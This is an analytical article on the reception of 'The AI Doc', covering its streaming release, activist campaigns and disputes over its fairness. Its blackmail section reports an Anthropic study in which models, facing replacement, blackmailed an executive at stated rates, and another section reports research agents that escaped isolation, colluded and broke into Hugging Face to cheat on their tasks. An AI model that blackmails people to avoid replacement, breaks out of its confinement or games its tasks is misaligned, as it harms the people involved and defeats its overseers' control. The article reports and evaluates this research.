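Audiences rated the film about as favourably as critics did. Of more than a hundred ratings from people who had bought tickets, 87 per cent were positive. These viewers had chosen to see a film about AI, and some may have gone because MIRI asked them to. One viewer complained on Rotten Tomatoes that the film skips how language models work, and that its questions to the company heads would embarrass a first-year journalism student. Another thought there was nothing to fear from AI and liked only the interviews with the "BIG guys".

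### From rental to Netflix

After its online release in April, the film moved to Peacock, a streaming service in the same corporate group as Focus Features, though it is unclear exactly when. Netflix added it on 15 September. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced this the same day and also listed Amazon Prime and YouTube.

The News International's *Netflix’s ‘The AI Doc’ sparks questions over its release timing* (2026) described the Netflix release as global, which is probably too strong. Netflix's page for the film has a notice for visitors in countries where it is unavailable, and lists audio and subtitles only in English and Latin American Spanish. A reader in Australia commented under the Center for Humane Technology's announcement that she could not watch it on Amazon Prime or through the YouTube link either.

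The Center wrote that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see the film conveniently. That is an estimate of how many people have access, and the number who have watched it at home is unknown. Even a small fraction of those with access would be far more than the roughly hundred thousand people who saw it in American cinemas. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* quotes Tristan Harris, the Center's co-founder, as wanting the film to do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change, which suggests he had hoped for an audience on that scale.

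The News International also reported that some people online called the film "propaganda" and found the date of its Netflix release suspicious because fear of AI was high at the time. According to the newspaper, Amodei had written a long essay calling for slower AI development, and Altman and Musk had backed the push for safety. The article mentions funding from the Open Society and Ford foundations, but offers no evidence that either chose the date or shaped the film. The date may also reflect a common release pattern, in which films go from cinemas to rental, then to a service the studio's owner controls, and then to a rival that pays for them.

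Campaigners openly used the film to recruit supporters. The Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founders Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando all appear in the film, asked its readers to share it with five people and hold screenings to create "massive public pressure". On its web page for the film, the Center offers a discussion guide and invites viewers to join a movement with seven principles. Some of these match the demands at the end of the film, such as international limits on AI and legal liability for the companies. Others concern jobs, personal data and chatbots that pretend to be human, and are much closer to what critics focused on AI's present harms wanted the film to cover.

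### October, after the break-in

By the autumn, some of what the film warned about had happened. In July, AI agents created by OpenAI researchers broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pozirekides (2026), in *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack*, writes that hundreds of agents took about 17,000 actions on the platform's systems over two days. OpenAI had isolated the agents from the internet and from each other, but they got out and worked together to cheat on their tasks.

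Netflix released its own short documentary about the attack, *AI Gone Wild*, on 12 October, and Kokotajlo speaks in it too. Its makers used AI to generate the agents' voices, whereas Roher and Tyrell's team had kept AI out of its creative work. The Netflix film reconstructs a single event from investigators' findings, while Roher had mostly predictions to work from.

On 8 October, Roher and Harris discussed the film on the news programme Democracy Now!, which introduced them by mentioning the year's AI-driven hacks and other incidents. Roher said he was "really scared" and was struggling to keep what he had learned apart from the rest of his life. He sounded much less settled than he does at the end of the film, though he had not necessarily given up on apocaloptimism, which was never meant to cure fear. Harris compared the competition between companies and countries to an arms race. He thinks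 it will change only when the people in it become more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to each other.

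## The dispute over how the film treats AI risk

People who follow AI closely already knew the film's arguments, and often its cast, so they judged it mostly on whether it presented each camp properly. Some of them agreed that it did, despite disagreeing about almost everything else.

### The viewers who thought it fair

Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, called the film brilliant. He thought ordinary viewers could follow its case for existential risk, and that the case was strong enough to win the argument. He heard only one argument from the optimists, that technology has been good for people before and so will be good again. He accepts that past false alarms count for something, but not that they answer Yudkowsky's worry about sharing a planet with much smarter beings, since no earlier technology had aims of its own. The blogger Aella left the cinema angry with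 the optimists for arguing this way. Mowshowitz was glad Roher let them talk, because he thinks it shows newcomers that nobody has a good argument for not worrying at all.

An edited film is limited evidence for that conclusion. Mowshowitz himself mentions the economist Robin Hanson's point that better arguments against existential risk exist. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his review added that a film-maker can ask many questions and keep only the answers that suit the story. The team had at least 3,300 pages of transcripts, and 104 minutes of talk would fill perhaps 60, so the film omits almost all of that material. However, Mowshowitz reports that Guillaume Verdon, the best-known accelerationist in the cast, found the film good and fairly balanced in the end. Verdon would have had reason to complain if the editors had cut his best points.

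Tyler Cowen, an economist who is much less worried than Mowshowitz, found the film better and smarter than he had expected because Roher let intelligent people argue different sides. He thought the ending was easy to mock, with its calls for a citizens' movement, negotiations with China and a big say for trade unions. Cowen expects the national security establishment to make the final decisions whatever the public wants. Mowshowitz replied that people can influence those officials, who can also take part in international agreements. Cowen may be right about who will decide, but that doesn't affect whether the danger is real. The National Interest's *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* (2026) took the ending more seriously. It argued that Congress must not stay passive, and praised the film for covering the whole debate without oversimplifying it.

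Aaronson thought Roher had done about as well as anyone could in 100 minutes. He did not think all the speakers equally deserved a hearing, but he called the film an excellent introduction for anyone new to the debate and said he would have a hard time improving on its message. His wife Dana, also a computer scientist, thought Roher never stopped playing the clueless everyman, even with the most important people in AI, and so wasted his chance to ask them anything deeper than whether we are all going to die.

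MIRI had campaigned to fill the cinemas, and it also published a guide for people who had seen the film, *The AI Doc Your Questions Answered* (2026). The guide recommends the film as a place to start, but also covers the alignment problem, which the film leaves out. In the guide's example, an AI trained to paint your house red may have learned to seek your approval, to like bright colours, or to enjoy moving its arm. You cannot tell which by looking at the house, and the difference may only show when the AI is somewhere new. MIRI also rejects the film's remedy, Harris's narrow path, which avoids a shutdown. It wants a long international ban on building AI smarter than people, with governments checking compliance by tracking the specialised chips.

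### Weiss-Blatt's objections

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, made the opposite case in Techdirt. She accuses the film of false balance because she thinks Roher gave the doomers too much credit. TheWrap's critic had also accused it of false balance in January, but for giving the company heads too much credit. Weiss-Blatt objects to Roher's putting Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction.

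Yudkowsky is easy to criticize because he has no conventional academic career. Weiss-Blatt's list of the film's doomers leaves out Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, who appears in the film and has signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence. His reputation makes it hard to argue that only the doomers' critics have expertise, though it doesn't make him right.

Weiss-Blatt also complains that the film makes its frightened speakers look moderate by leaving out their most extreme proposals. She quotes Yudkowsky's statement in *Time* that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and says that Leahy wants a twenty-year pause in AI development. The airstrike line is genuine, but Yudkowsky proposed it as a way to enforce a worldwide moratorium, which Weiss-Blatt's phrase about bombing labs does little to convey. His colleagues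 at MIRI have since drafted a treaty of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

Weiss-Blatt still has a point, because the film ends by asking for international action, and viewers might want to know that one of the best-known advocates of a ban would risk a war to enforce it. Leaving this out makes the film less frightening, though she could answer that the omission also makes the frightening predictions easier to believe.

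Weiss-Blatt's treatment of Harris is less careful in one place. In the film, he is visibly moved when Roher hopes that AI might help with his father's cancer. Weiss-Blatt says Harris has argued elsewhere against looking to AI for such help. But in the interview she quotes, he says only that he would not accept a cure for his mother's cancer if it meant the extinction of everyone a year later, and very few people would accept a cure on those terms.

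### The money behind Harris's organisation

Weiss-Blatt's more serious complaint is that the film presents Harris as standing between the two camps, although the Center for Humane Technology took $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk. The Institute's grant page, *Center for Humane Technology* (2023), confirms the amount and lists the purpose as AI policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk [existential risk] community".

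The $500,000 grant is a small part of the Center's income. Grantable's *Center for Humane Technology*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $10.0 million from 61 funders between 2020 and 2025. The Ford Foundation gave the same amount between 2020 and 2022, largely for work on ethical design, and the Packard Foundation gave $600,000 in 2025. The Future of Life Institute published its grant in October 2023, months after Harris had begun warning film-makers about AI, so his opinions did not come from the money. But the grant's stated purpose shows that the Institute regarded the Center as part of the existential-risk camp, which makes it hard to see Harris as a neutral guide.

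His part in starting the film matters more than the grant. Kwan had told Focus Features about unnamed callers from Silicon Valley. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, he tells Harris and Raskin that "you guys reached out to us". Tremper first heard of the subject when Kwan sent him a talk by the two men. Raskin says on the podcast that since that talk he and Harris have called for an AI equivalent of *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war that left Ronald Reagan depressed. Harris agrees and hopes Roher's film can serve that purpose.

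Harris helped to start the film, spoke in it at length and hoped it would change policy. In the week it opened, the Center wrote in *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday* that seeing the film was just the start, and sent readers to its own campaign, the Human Movement. The Center's page for the film lists the Center for AI Safety, where Dan Hendrycks works, as an ally. Harris was therefore not a disinterested expert, though none of this was secret.

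### Did an AI learn blackmail on its own?

Weiss-Blatt calls three statements in the film false or misleading. The best known concerns blackmail. *Apocaloptimism & Why We Should Probably Stop Letting Billionaires Grade Their Own Homework* (Chatfield, 2026) quotes the film's version, in which Anthropic gave an AI access to a simulated company's emails. The AI read that the company was about to replace it and that the lead engineer was having an affair, then blackmailed the engineer "on its own". When Roher asks whether anyone taught it to do that, Ladish says it learned to by itself. Weiss-Blatt replies that Anthropic's researchers put strong pressure on the model and tried hundreds of prompts to get this result.

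The engineer comes from Anthropic's first short account, published with its model Claude Opus 4. *Agentic Misalignment*, also published in 2025, described the research more fully. Anthropic's researchers had 16 models from several companies play "Alex", an agent that reads a fictional firm's email and can send messages without approval. In the main version, they instructed Alex to promote American interests. The emails then showed that the firm was taking a more global outlook, that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex that day with a model that shared this outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair.

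The researchers also ruled out the ethical alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The prompt told the models to think about their next steps, but it did not tell them to blackmail anyone.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent and GPT-4o in 15 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original prompt, but did in 12 per cent of runs after the researchers added a little to it. None of the models misbehaved when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals.

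Weiss-Blatt is right that the researchers constructed the situation that led to blackmail, and a sentence saying so would have made the film more accurate. But she goes too far when she says they ensured that blackmail would be the default, because several models in the same situation mostly chose something else. Anthropic also found that models often misbehaved in these tests even when directly ordered not to. Willison points out in a blog post, also called *Agentic Misalignment*, that the problem was not unique to Anthropic's models.

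Ladish's answer is true if Roher meant to ask whether anyone had instructed the model to blackmail people. The phrase "learned on its own" is less precise. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers now trace the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". If so, people unintentionally taught the models to do it.

When Anthropic published the study, it knew of no such case outside a test. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 has since shown that AI agents can seriously damage real systems that nobody told them to attack. But those agents were trying to cheat on their tasks, not to save themselves, so the break-in supports the general worry the film raises better than it supports the blackmail story.

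### Sandwiches and drinking water

Leahy says in the film that there is more regulation on selling a sandwich than on AI. Weiss-Blatt calls this plainly false and lists laws that already apply to AI, including consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and employment laws. She quotes Lina Khan, who wrote for the Federal Trade Commission that "AI is covered by existing laws."

But most of these laws also apply to sandwich shops, so they don't show which of the two has more rules. Chatfield also quotes a longer version of the line, in which Leahy's comparison is with "building potentially a world-ending AGI". Leahy was talking about making a dangerous system, while most of Weiss-Blatt's list concerns what companies do with ordinary ones.

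When work on the film began in 2023, hardly any binding law dealt specifically with building advanced AI. Since August 2025, however, the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a permit to train a model, whereas an American sandwich shop normally needs one to open. Leahy's line was therefore a fair joke about 2023 but too sweeping by 2026, and Weiss-Blatt mostly rebuts a different claim.

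In the third statement, Karen Hao says that because of data centres, people are "literally at risk, potentially of running out of drinking water". Weiss-Blatt replies that Hao had to correct a water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. That mistake is a good reason for Roher to have checked what she told him, but it is in the book, and her line in the film contains no figure.

Weiss-Blatt's local data are more useful. She quotes a *Washington Post* report that data centres in Maricopa County, a drought-prone part of Arizona, used about 905 million gallons of water in a year, while the county's golf courses used 29 billion. That is about 3 per cent of the golf courses' use and, by her reckoning, 0.1 per cent of the county's total. These figures are strong evidence that data centres are not draining the whole region, but weaker evidence about a small town with one limited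 supply, because a county total can hide a local shortage.

She adds that most of the water goes back to its source, but whether it does depends on the cooling system. A closed loop reuses the same water, while evaporative cooling loses much of it to the air. Hao could be right about a particular town, which the film would have needed to name, but the line is misleading as a general statement about data centres.

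### Is the film alarmist?

The film's most frightening claims come from particular speakers. JoBlo's *The trailer for a new documentary about the dangers of AI* highlights Yudkowsky's phrase "abrupt extermination" and Harris's remark about children who may not reach high school, but neither is Roher's own conclusion. Wang describes the film's argument to Harris as "this is bad", then "it's good", then "it's both", followed by the question of what to do. Kwan says he hopes viewers leave certain of only one thing, that "the default path we're on is not the one we want". An accelerationist would reject that claim, but it is much weaker than a prediction that everyone will die.

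Still, film-makers are partly responsible for what they let people say. All three disputed statements make AI or its makers look worse, and according to Weiss-Blatt nobody on screen qualifies them. Chatfield, a cartoonist who liked the film and seems to have been the kind of viewer it was made for, believed what its speakers said. He told his readers afterwards that nobody taught the machine to blackmail. He also repeated the claim about AI uncovering the patterns of the universe, one of the claims Bender had objected to.

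Others came away much less alarmed. Hyman Rosen, an accelerationist who commented on Aaronson's review, thought that nearly all the film's pessimists were worried about lost jobs, concentrated wealth and human misuse. Aaronson replied that Kokotajlo and several others clearly say that AGI would be unsafe for people for much the same reason that people are unsafe for orangutans. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) describes a panel after a May screening that talked mainly about how society builds and regulates AI and who benefits. These few reactions suggest that the extinction argument does not keep viewers from noticing the film's other concerns. The film is careless with some of its evidence but fairly restrained in its conclusions, so the charge of alarmism fits certain passages better than the whole film.

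### Is it too soft on the companies?

The charge that the film is soft on the executives is stronger. Roher asks them about having children and whether all will be well. He also asks Altman a good practical question, which MIRI quotes, about what steps "the head honchos" will take to keep AI safe. Altman describes his plan to test AI and release it gradually. Roher looks confused, and Altman adds that this is less flashy than a scientist inventing a perfectly safe system, but is what he thinks will happen.

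MIRI objects that tests on one model cannot show how a much more capable one would behave in a situation nobody has seen before. Roher could have raised this without any mathematics by asking what OpenAI would do if it learned too late that a model was unsafe.

He could also have asked Altman about OpenAI's own record. In 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI smarter than people, then disbanded it about ten months later, very probably before Altman's interview. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the team, are both in the film. MIRI quotes Amodei putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent, and points out that NASA allows at most a 1-in-270 chance of killing a crew. An obvious question for Amodei was how high the risk would have to be before he stopped building AI.

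Mowshowitz defends the friendly approach because Roher lacks the knowledge to ask the hard questions Mowshowitz would have liked, and because executives talk more earnestly when nobody is attacking them. The makers have said they also had to offer terms the executives would accept. But Roher was not working alone. Tremper says that, besides the preliminary interviews, he had confidential sources among current or former employees of every lab. The team could have prepared a few awkward questions for Roher to ask politely. He may have asked some that the editors cut, but the audience doesn't hear the answers either way, so Dana's complaint about wasted access seems right.

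The missing questions also affect what viewers make of the AI race. The executives describe themselves as trapped in it, and the film includes the argument that whichever company cares least about safety will win. Mowshowitz thinks this argument is weak because it assumes that making a model safer makes it less useful, which he says has not been true so far, and that the companies are roughly level. If he is right, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have more freedom to be careful than they suggest, and Roher could have asked them about this when he interviewed them.
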